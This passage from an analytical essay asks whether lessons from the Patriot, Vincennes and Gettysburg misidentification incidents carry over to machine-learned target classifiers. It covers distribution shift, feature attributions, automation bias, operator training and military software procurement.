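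Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar pictures were rare. Suppose that 1 picture in 100 is unfamiliar, and that the software flags 80% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 pictures, it would flag 575, only 80 of them unfamiliar, and miss the other 20 unfamiliar ones. Analysts with a day to examine photographs could tolerate these errors. A Patriot crew with under a minute could not investigate each flag, and if it held fire at every flag, it would sometimes let a missile through.

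Shaya proposes a simpler check based on the angle of the radar picture, which is always known. The software compares this angle with those in the training data for each candidate vehicle, and passes the picture to an analyst when the gap is too large. This is a written rule around a learned model, much like a limit on running hours would have been at Dhahran. The rule doesn't need to detect anything strange in the picture, but it covers only conditions that somebody thought to record, and would not help with unfamiliar terrain.

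His last experiment shows why the check should be made separately for each vehicle. He trained networks on pictures of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of the other ten types only at 15. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised the 30 types 69% of the time and the other ten only 9% of the time. They labelled nearly 90% of the pictures of those ten as one of the 30. Apparently they had learned that a picture taken at 60 degrees must show one of the 30. Networks trained with no 60-degree pictures of any vehicle did better on the ten, recognising them 22% of the time.

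An army could easily create this situation, because it can photograph its own vehicles from every side and the enemy's only when it gets the chance. Users would see the network mostly work at 60 degrees and have little reason to doubt it. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but he reports no confidence values, and the network had no way to answer "unknown".

### What Patriot and Oko leave out

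Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that autonomous weapons make accidents more dangerous because they can do more harm, but that they do not add new kinds of failure. The claim about kinds of failure is partly right for distribution shift, since changes in class frequencies or in meanings can cause both written rules and learned models to fail.

Their paper also describes an older failure that resembles this one more closely than Patriot does. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built controllers that adjusted their own parameters to fit data while running a machine. Some worked steadily for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then recovered. During the steady periods, the data had been too uniform to determine the right parameters, so the parameters had drifted without any visible effect. As with a network trained only on bare soil, good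 performance on narrow data had hidden how much those data left undetermined.

The Patriot case understates the risk of learned classifiers in two ways. Patriot's criteria were written down, but people can discover that a network relies on the ground in an image only if they suspect it and test for it. Patriot's display also showed a symbol without a confidence score. A learned system could show "90%" beside the same wrong label, and a crew might reasonably treat that number as a second piece of evidence for the label.

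The older rule-based failures overstate the risk of machine learning when engineers can collect examples of the conditions that caused them. For example, a model trained on several autumns of satellite recordings might have learned to dismiss sunlight on clouds. But the alignment of September 1983 may have been the first since Oko went on duty. If so, a learned model would have had no recordings of one to train on.

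## Whether operators understood the older systems better

The engineers who could read the code of Patriot and Aegis were not the people who used the systems in battle. A common objection to learned classifiers is that nobody can say why they gave a particular label, whereas people understood the older systems. This objection applies to crews only if they had some other understanding of the older systems that they would lose with a learned model.

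"Understanding" can mean at least four things here:

| What a person understands | What it lets them do | Example from Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Trace how an input becomes an output | Work out the clock error from the shortened 0.1 |
| The rules in outline | Describe roughly what counts for or against a label | A track that enters a prohibited zone loses points |
| The limits | Tell in which conditions the system goes wrong | It can't track a Scud after about 20 hours' running |
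| The current state | Tell what the system is doing now, and with what information | This battery has no Mode 1 codes loaded |

A person can have one of these without the others. In February 1991, the engineers in Alabama knew Patriot's code but not how long the battery at Dhahran had been running. The crew could easily have found that out, but they had no figure for how long it could safely run.

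Patriot crews could learn an outline of the rules from the Army's manual, which explained the points system. Two shootdowns by Aegis cruisers, 36 years apart, help show how well crews knew their systems' limits and current state.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily throughout its flight.

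The crew, not Aegis, decided that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter, largely because of a reading from an IFF console. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

The console accepted replies only from a chosen area, which did not follow an aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand. The operator selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, then left the area over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew several miles away. During that time the console registered a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it, because the atmosphere that day was carrying radio signals unusually far. Aegis's record of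 the flight contained only replies in Mode III, which airliners use.

The operator may not have known that the area did not move on its own, which would mean he did not know the rules even in outline. Or he may have known and forgotten to move it, which would mean he had lost track of the console's current state. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis on the incident, lists two of Fogarty's recommendations that would cover both possibilities. Fogarty recommended that the Navy make the area follow the selected track and check that operators were familiar with the console's settings.

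The crew then came to believe that the aircraft was descending towards them. The four large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers showed each track's identity, position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the number, wait, read it again and compare the two.

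Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, foresaw this problem in the 1970s. He had served on warships with earlier versions of such systems during the Vietnam War. According to *Machine Failing*, he argued fiercely for an indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but did not get one. A computer can easily calculate this rate. Aegis recorded the airliner at 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship and at 13,500 feet when it hit 21 seconds later, a climb of about 1,600 feet a minute.

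The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have seen at a glance from the read-out in front of him that the aircraft's altitude was rising, but he relied on what his team told him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the investigators. This was nearly the opposite of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

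The crew's version even reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe first described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour.

### Where the descent came from

The reason the crew reported a descent is still disputed. Fogarty, advised by Navy medical experts, suggested that stress had led a petty officer to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected. He also suggested that the petty officer had simply confused range with altitude, or had read out only ranges, which others mistook for altitudes.

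The numbers fit the simpler explanation fairly well. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the petty officer had reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. If the petty officer mistook ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles for altitudes of 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet, the aircraft would seem to be descending at exactly that rate. He also recalled an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles.

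Dotterway defends a third explanation, based partly on interviews with Rogers. Ships in a group share their tracks over a data link, and each track has a four-digit number so that everyone can refer to the same aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while another ship, USS Sides, entered it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting anyone. A third ship happened to give 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet that was descending more than 100 nautical miles away. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, somebody typed in the number and reported the A-6's movements instead of the airliner's.

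The computer also had a separate internal number for the airliner, which stayed the same throughout, but the crew could not see it.

The ship's recordings contain some evidence for this account. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the supposed F-14, whereas the airliner's highest recorded speed was 385 knots.

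Dotterway's statistics are weaker evidence than they seem. She calculated the correlation between time and 18 altitudes that crew members remembered, where −1 is a perfectly steady descent and 0 is no trend. The result was −0.49. After she removed the altitudes close to the airliner's real altitude and some that seemed out of place, it was −0.84. But this removed most of the evidence against a descent, so a stronger correlation was to be expected. Several of the remaining memories put the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which the airliner fell through about half a minute after the first missile hit it. Fogarty thought that at least one crew member had remembered that moment.

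Fogarty's finding that no two aircraft shared the number 4131 does not refute Dotterway's argument, which is about 4474. The timing is a bigger problem. In Rogers' account, false reports of a descent began when the airliner was about 20 miles away, but Fogarty concluded that Rogers received correct altitudes until it was about 15 miles away. Nobody recorded the crew's voices, so both versions depend partly on memory. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation that put much of the blame on the numbering.

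Crowe thought the false report of a descent was unlikely to have settled the decision by itself, while Crist thought it might have been pivotal.

Under either explanation in the dispute, the crew didn't know the system's current state, which they could have learned without reading any code. If somebody confused range with altitude, he misunderstood which number he was reading, and if somebody called up the A-6, he misunderstood which aircraft the number 4474 now referred to. A clear "climbing" on the large screen would have helped in either case, and Crowe recommended looking into such an indicator. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays of critical information about approaching targets.

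A person under stress who unconsciously distorts data to fit an attack might misread a better display too. Stress is therefore the explanation that least supports the idea that understanding the system would have prevented the shootdown.

### The Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the ships.

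A ship can normally recognise a returning jet by its IFF replies, or by its position on Link 16, a radio network that connects ships and aircraft. Both had been unreliable for weeks. Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the missiles were launched. The IFF faults were intermittent. Sometimes the display kept showing old IFF information, and sometimes the system failed to match IFF replies with the radar data that ships shared.

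Intermittent faults are particularly hard on operators because a system may stop working after someone has checked it. Several people who stood watch on the Gettysburg told investigators that IFF often failed, so some of the crew knew its limits. But according to TWZ, the people on duty during the shootdown did not know it had failed. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

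Some invented numbers show how much this belief can matter. Suppose that one in five unidentified objects approaching the ship is a missile and the rest are returning jets. Missiles never answer an IFF query, and a working system fails to get an answer from 2% of the jets. The chance that a silent object is a missile is then:

> IFF working: 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02) ≈ 93%
>
> IFF not working: 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 1) = 20%

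If IFF is off, every jet is silent too, so a crew can't use silence to tell a jet from a missile. A crew that wrongly believes IFF is on will be 93% sure that a silent object is a missile, even when four out of five silent objects are friendly jets. They could make this mistake even if they knew every line of the IFF software, but a reliable light warning them that IFF was off would correct it.

The crew had lost other information as well. They had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before they fired. A radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar. People on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody tagged the two jets "unknown". At about the time of the first launch, a military lawyer elsewhere in the carrier's group noticed that the supposed cruise missile was marked with the symbol for a friendly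 aircraft, but Marine Corps Times says almost five minutes passed without an order to stop firing. As on the Vincennes, correct information was on a screen but did not affect the decision in time.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and does not mention IFF. Training was clearly a problem, since the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. But someone who read only this summary would not learn that the identification system had failed, and could draw the wrong lesson for a future weapon.

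In its full investigation, the Navy blamed the captain partly because he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. This seems fair for the faults that people on board had already seen, but less fair for the full extent of the IFF trouble. A Navy officer told reporters that the service had discovered the trouble affected more than the cruisers and was paying to fix the software. Before that discovery, no captain could have known all the limits of his IFF system, even though engineers had written its software by hand.

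### What a learned classifier would change

If a future Aegis ship used a learned classifier to label tracks as airliners, fighters or missiles, its engineers could no longer trace a label through written rules, and its crew would lose a reliable outline of what counts for or against each label. Neither loss would have made much difference in the Vincennes or Gettysburg incidents. The new ship's IFF console, data link and track numbers could all stay rule-based and mislead its crew about the system's current state in the same ways, so both cases are valid analogies for this cause of failure.

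A learned classifier might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. The airliner was climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and answering in Mode III, and Fogarty puts commercial traffic in the Gulf at more than 1,000 flights a week, which would have given a model plenty of examples. Using the case to predict that a learned model will mistake airliners for fighters therefore overstates that risk. But the crew had correct altitudes and did not use them, so they might not have used a correct label either.

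A classifier on the Gettysburg would have needed information on whether IFF was working. A model that receives only "no reply" can't distinguish a silent jet from a dead IFF receiver. Engineers could add the health of the IFF system as an input if the ship can measure it, but that may not be possible when a fault is intermittent and nobody has noticed it.

### Explaining a label to the crew

Engineers can try to restore some of crews' understanding by adding an explanation to each label. One common kind, feature attribution, divides a classifier's score among its inputs. The toy classifier that separated missiles from aircraft is simple enough that its score can be divided exactly. Its score was 0.004 × speed + 0.05 × angle of descent, and it labelled anything above 6 a missile. An object at 900 m/s and 60 degrees scored 6.6.

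To explain that score, we first need something to compare the object with. Each input's contribution is then its weight multiplied by its difference from the comparison:

| Compared with | Contribution of speed | Contribution of angle |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary aircraft (250 m/s, 3 degrees) | +2.60 | +2.85 |
| An ordinary missile (1,500 m/s, 45 degrees) | −2.40 | +0.75 |

In the first row, the object's speed and angle both suggest a missile. In the second, it is slow for a missile but descending steeply. Both explanations are exactly right, but an operator might approve an attack after seeing the first and hesitate after seeing the second. The display's designer chose which comparison to show, and the crew may not know that anyone made that choice.

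For a picture, the result is usually a map. One method covers a small patch of the picture, runs the classifier again and records how far the score for its chosen label falls. It repeats this for every patch and colours those that mattered most. On the radar pictures in Shaya's tests, such a map might show that a network was relying on the ground around a vehicle. A tester with a few days and hundreds of pictures to compare would find this very useful.

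A saliency map is less useful to a crew with one image and under a minute to decide. It shows which parts of the image influenced the classifier's label, but not whether they justify it. If allied soldiers are driving a Soviet-made tank and the model labels it hostile, the brightest patch on the map may well be the turret. An operator would see that the label was based on the tank rather than the surrounding sand, and might trust the wrong label more.

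Operators can still use attribution to catch some errors that a confidence score hides. The toy classifier gave 99.9999% confidence to a false track that seemed to fly level at 5,000 m/s. An attribution would show that the whole score came from speed, and an operator who knew that no missile in the area flew that fast could reject the label. The operator needs knowledge that isn't in the model, since the attribution only shows where to apply it.

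A confidence score is quicker to read than a map, but a crew can rely on it only in conditions where somebody has checked it. In new conditions it can be badly wrong, as was the 90% confidence score that the US Air Force's experimental program produced.

Whether such displays help people catch wrong labels is a question for experiments with people, and the overall result of an experiment can mislead. Suppose that operators see 100 labels, ten of them wrong, first without explanations and then, in a comparable set, with them. These results are invented:

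| Display | Right labels accepted (of 90) | Wrong labels accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Label with explanation | 88 | 8 | 90 |

The explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 85% to 90%. But operators accepted more labels, both correct and wrong, and approved eight wrong labels instead of five. If each approval authorised an attack, the display with explanations would be more dangerous despite its better overall score. A useful experiment therefore has to include enough wrong labels and report separately how many of them people caught.

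It should also give people other work to do, as in a real battle. On the Vincennes, the console showed the altitude as a plain number, which is much easier to interpret than a coloured map, but an experienced officer did not look at it during the minutes when it mattered. This is a reason to doubt that a more complicated explanation on the same console would have helped him.

### Limits that somebody can teach

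A supporter of learned models could reply that crews never needed to see inside their machines, only to have a reliable sense of when to distrust them. The old cases largely support this. The crew at Dhahran needed to know to restart the computer well before it had run for 20 hours. The IFF operator on the Vincennes needed to remember that the listening area did not follow the aircraft. Both warnings are short, and crews could follow them without understanding binary fractions or radio circuits.

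But someone has to know the system's limits to write the card. An engineer who designed the IFF console could have written its warning as soon as it was finished, and the warning would have applied to every aircraft an operator selected. A learned model has no written rules to base such a warning on, so people have to find its limits by testing.

Their findings are also less definite. The accuracy of Shaya's radar networks varied so much between angles equally far from the training angles that a card listing their average accuracy would understate it for some angles and greatly overstate it for others.

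Testing every condition separately also takes a lot of work. Suppose an army wants to use a classifier in five kinds of terrain, at four viewing angles and with three sensors, which makes 60 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one combination is below 1%, testers need about 300 trials without an error. Covering all 60 would take about 18,000 trials, which would still miss any condition that nobody had thought of, such as smoke.

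The contrast with rule-based systems is real but easy to exaggerate. Israeli soldiers found Patriot's time limit by measuring its performance in use, and the US Navy learned how widespread its IFF problem was only after the Gettysburg had shot down a jet. Engineers could in principle have derived both limits from the software, but in practice people discovered them much as they would those of a learned model. Even a known limit helps only if the person at the console knows about it, and on the Gettysburg people did not reliably share what they knew with others on the ship.

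Crews often lacked the understanding that mattered of older systems, so the argument that learned weapons would take it away is weak. A better argument is that the military can sometimes tell crews beforehand an exact limit of a rule-based system, which holds for every case the rule covers, but can usually give them only error rates under tested conditions for a learned classifier. Anyone who judges this risk by the Vincennes and Gettysburg incidents will underestimate it, because in both cases the military could have given crews a short, accurate warning about the equipment before anyone fired.

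## Overtrust, training and procurement

The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong label, and the crew of the Vincennes ignored correct altitudes. Neither mistake depended much on how engineers had written the software. Lessons about what operators expect of a machine, how a military trains them and how it buys the machine may well therefore apply to learned models too.

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead to errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong output, for example by firing at a jet that the machine labelled as a missile. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses both terms.

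Loss of vigilance is a separate problem. People's attention fades after hours of watching a system that seems to be working, so even an operator who distrusts the machine can miss a failure.

### What happened to Patriot's crews

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the logic for the automatic mode had come from. It came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There would have been no airliners or friendly jets at that height, and in a nuclear war the Army could tolerate some mistakes. Patriot worked lower down, among aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

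In its first guidance for Patriot, in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Scuds in 1991. The Army was very pleased with the results, although scientists disputed how well Patriot had worked and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army then came to rely on automatic mode while cutting crews' training and experience.

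Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything. This is Hawley's own account, but he is modest about what his field can predict. He says it can predict the kinds of error people will make much better than how many they will make, or when.

Army investigators criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". Crews qualified by carrying out procedures correctly, which taught them little about judging whether a label made sense. Hawley calls such operators brittle, like the software, because they do well in situations they have practised and badly in others. Longer drills would not have kept crews vigilant either. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed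 by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect them to.

He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This can be written as a simple formula. If the software gives a wrong label in a fraction *e* of cases, and the crew catches a fraction *c* of those, then:

> Wrong labels that the crew approves = *e* × (1 − *c*)

When *c* is zero, pressing the button adds no protection, so semi-automatic mode is as dangerous as automatic mode. The formula holds for any kind of software, but the value of *c* for Patriot crews in 2003 is unknown. Hawley's claim is plausible and his experience gives it some weight, but it is not a measurement of *c*.

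After 2003 the Army began teaching crews to question the Patriot system's labels, using the shootdowns as examples. It did not lengthen the training much, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

He doesn't want crews to distrust everything, since a crew that checked every track in a heavy attack could let missiles through.

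### Army and Navy habits

If overtrust comes partly from training and orders, two services with similar machines could overtrust them to different degrees. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis for this reason. The two systems have a similar range of automatic modes, but the Army and Navy used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify a track, even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might not be working properly.

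The CSET paper describes the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. The comparison makes it plausible that an organisation can teach people to trust a machine too much. It can't show which approach is safer, because each service had only a few accidents and the two had different jobs to do. The paper also came out a month before the Gettysburg shot down an American jet. It says that Aegis had identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, whereas the Navy's investigation found only that Aegis had recorded the flight correctly.

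The 1991 manual is also less cautious than it first appears. It tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. The manual therefore taught them to doubt the equipment, but to treat the lack of a correct reply as reliable when under pressure. Replacing Aegis's software with a learned model would not change such an instruction.

### Experiments with advice from an "AI"

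Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested overtrust in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds each and without a clear view of the whole aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and whether this adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

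Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They explain this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

These figures do not measure automation bias directly, because someone who switches to a right answer has used the advice well. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so listening to an adviser was often sensible. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

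A successor deals with some of these problems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university, and looked separately at wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could have checked it against the picture:

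| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trials in which people followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is more relevant to weapons because the row above it also counts trials in which the advice was right. The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets still did much better after these adjustments. Their training may be the reason, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it.

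They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and treat this as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of machines. That figure is doubtful because it seems to count anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice as rejecting it. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have produced about 524 trials. The paper has 516, so it appears to include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed.

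Neither experiment compared a learned model with written rules, and the "AI" was only a description on a screen. But the cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%). Testing mattered more, as they switched in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it had not. This is weak evidence that trust depends more on a machine's reputation than on how it works, in which case overtrust should carry over to learned models. It also suggests that even well-trained people could go wrong, because a classifier that scores 97% on familiar ground and 23% in new terrain could honestly be described as "extensively tested".

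The experiments did not measure the effects of boredom. Participants completed ten short rounds, which are very different from a night shift, and none had watched the adviser be right a thousand times before it made a mistake.

### How the operator's job shrank

Overtrust might matter more now that operators have less to do. Bode and Watts catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems from around the world and concluded that human control had shrunk in small steps over decades. In the Second World War, the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight calculated how far ahead of a plane to aim, but a gunner still tracked the plane and fired. As aircraft and missiles became faster, designers handed more of the work to computers, until the operator mainly supervised.

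Bode and Watts call the operator's remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex". The operator has little to do most of the time, then has seconds to decide whether a machine with more information is wrong. A weapon may formally need a person's approval, but at that speed the approval can become a brief chance to object. No government had to decide that this was acceptable, because each step looked like a modest improvement on the one before. Bode and Watts worry that this limited role has become the norm for new weapons.

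In their view, control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, knows enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice. A learned model makes the first condition harder to meet. The other two depend mostly on time, displays and training.

Their catalogue is better evidence of what the machines can do than of how crews use them. Air defence also had a special reason to automate, because crews have so little time to respond to a missile. When a learned model picks out trucks in drone footage, an analyst may have hours to check the results. The old pattern is therefore a good guide to what will happen to operators of fast weapons, but for slower ones it is only a warning that the same habits can spread to where they aren't needed.

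### Three theories of where accidents come from

Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, attributes accidents to the structure of the system. Its parts interact in ways that nobody foresees (complexity), and one event leads to the next before anyone can step in (tight coupling). It is hard to combine the strict central control that tight coupling requires with the on-the-spot improvisation that complexity requires. A learned classifier would not loosen the coupling, which depends on how fast the weapon has to act, and it would probably make the interactions harder to foresee. The theory therefore predicts that accidents will continue however well crews train, but it doesn't predict how often, so a long safe period wouldn't be evidence against it.

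Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and electricity grids were more optimistic. They found that some organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the habits of these organisations. They study every near miss and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for anything odd, keep a few people fully aware of what is going on, practise dealing with surprises, and let anyone stop an operation.

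Hawley says that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. The Navy reportedly adopted such practices on Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes. They evidently weren't working on the Gettysburg in 2024, where only some of the crew knew that IFF often failed. The practices may not work, or the Navy may have let them lapse.

On this theory, an army can use learned models safely if its people have the time and skill to catch mistakes. Dietterich cites face recognition software that the South Wales police used at 15 public events. It correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers who can check each alarm calmly might still find it useful, but an officer in a gunfight could not check any, and Dietterich argues that police should not use the software in that situation. A Patriot crew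 is closer to the officer in the gunfight because it has a minute or less to decide.

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues for a third theory, that many military accidents begin years earlier, when armed forces buy software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future users try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much. Users end up with confusing displays, weaknesses that nobody thought to look for, and known faults that nobody will pay to fix.

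An early Patriot control panel was so sensitive, Hawley told Ding, that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. The crew controlled the ship through touch screens and had been confused about which station was in control. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on control design. When it later surveyed crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical throttles.

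Asking users is not always enough, though. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted an altitude indicator on Aegis, told Ding that the Navy advised his company, but through senior officers who had never operated such a system. He also granted that some of his managers' objections were fair, such as the limited space on the screen. Nearly all large American military software of the period came from a waterfall process, so we would expect to find one behind almost any accident. To know how much the process adds to the risk, we would need to compare these systems with similar ones that armed forces bought in another way.

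### The Kabul airlift

Ding offers one such comparison. In August 2021, the US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. It scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that builds programs in short cycles and keeps asking users what they need. As the number of flights grew, the software had trouble loading. Within 12 hours, the team had made several repairs with help from people in the operations centre. Ding believes that a waterfall project could not have done this. The contractor's programme that Kessel Run had replaced supports his view, since it had involved users very little ten years after it started.

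He acknowledges that the case covers a single mission, and that a failure might have left a plane in the air without fuel or forced it to land in a country that wouldn't accept its passengers. He doubts that the same method would suit nuclear command and control.

Another difference, which matters more for learned classifiers, is whether users can see the fault. When a schedule will not load, users can see the problem and describe it to a programmer, but a wrong label looks like any other label to a crew. Close contact with users speeds up the repair of faults they notice, but a crew that shoots down a misclassified jet may think it succeeded until somebody identifies the wreckage.

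Ding says that lessons from older automation software can "directly apply" to new technologies such as AI. He covers the differences between AI and older software in one sentence and a reference to another paper. He is right about displays and controls, because a bad touch screen is just as confusing when the software behind it is a learned model. His point about hidden weaknesses also carries over, and may be even more important for learned models. Pilots and crews know that jets come home with broken IFF sets, and engineers need to hear this before they collect training data. His point about late changes carries over less clearly, because engineers can retrain a model without redesigning it. A late correction may therefore be cheaper than it was for Patriot, but only if engineers can get the right examples and test the retrained model.

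### What learned models change

When a weapon uses a learned model, procurement also involves the people who collect and label the data. A contractor already stands between the user and the programmer. A pilot's remark about broken IFF sets may have to pass through the contractor to another company, whose staff decide which recordings to keep and how to label them. Investigators could easily overlook that company. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which built Aegis.

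Updates can also make what a crew has learned out of date. Hawley says that trust should grow slowly, from experience of when a system works and when it doesn't. If a crew checks 50 labels a day and receives a retrained model every 30 days, it checks 1,500 labels from each version. With 5% of labels wrong, the crew would see about 75 mistakes and might notice a pattern, but with 0.1% wrong it would see only one or two before the model changed.

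Older software had a version of this problem. Boeing added a program called MCAS to its 737 Max airliner to help prevent stalls but, according to Kahn and colleagues' CSET paper, did not explain it well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing could have told pilots in a few sentences what the program did and when, whereas an army that retrained a model would have to test it to learn what to tell its crews.

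Greater accuracy can cause trouble too. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite in the cadet study, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Some invented numbers show what that could do to a crew:

| System | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Share the crew catches | Wrong labels approved |
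|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Learned model, same checking | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Learned model, less checking | 20 | 10% | 18 |

The better classifier leads to more wrong approvals if the crew almost stops checking. But a model with fewer than ten wrong labels per 1,000 would beat the old system even if nobody checked, as long as its error rate stayed that low. If the crew learns to trust the model in familiar conditions and then moves somewhere new, errors can multiply while checking stays at 10%.

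Overtrust, lost vigilance and late feedback from users are therefore valid analogies, and among the best the old cases provide. All three can occur in a system without written rules. The Patriot case probably understates overtrust in a learned model that is nearly always right in training, and Ding's cases understate the number of people a user's warning has to reach. The Army's poor training is different because it was a choice. How well the crews of 2003 predict the behavior of a new weapon's operators depends partly on how long the new operators train and how often their instructors show them a wrong label.

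## Deliberate deception by an enemy

Nobody was trying to fool the software when Patriot shot down the Tornado or when Oko reported missiles that did not exist. Those accidents show how a system can fail by chance, but an enemy can look for a failure and then cause it repeatedly. Suppose a classifier always mislabels one kind of track, which makes up 1 in 100,000 tracks in normal use. It would probably pass 30,000 random trials without an error. If an enemy identified that kind of track and flew nothing else, the classifier would be wrong every time. This applies equally to classifiers that use written rules and those that use learned models.

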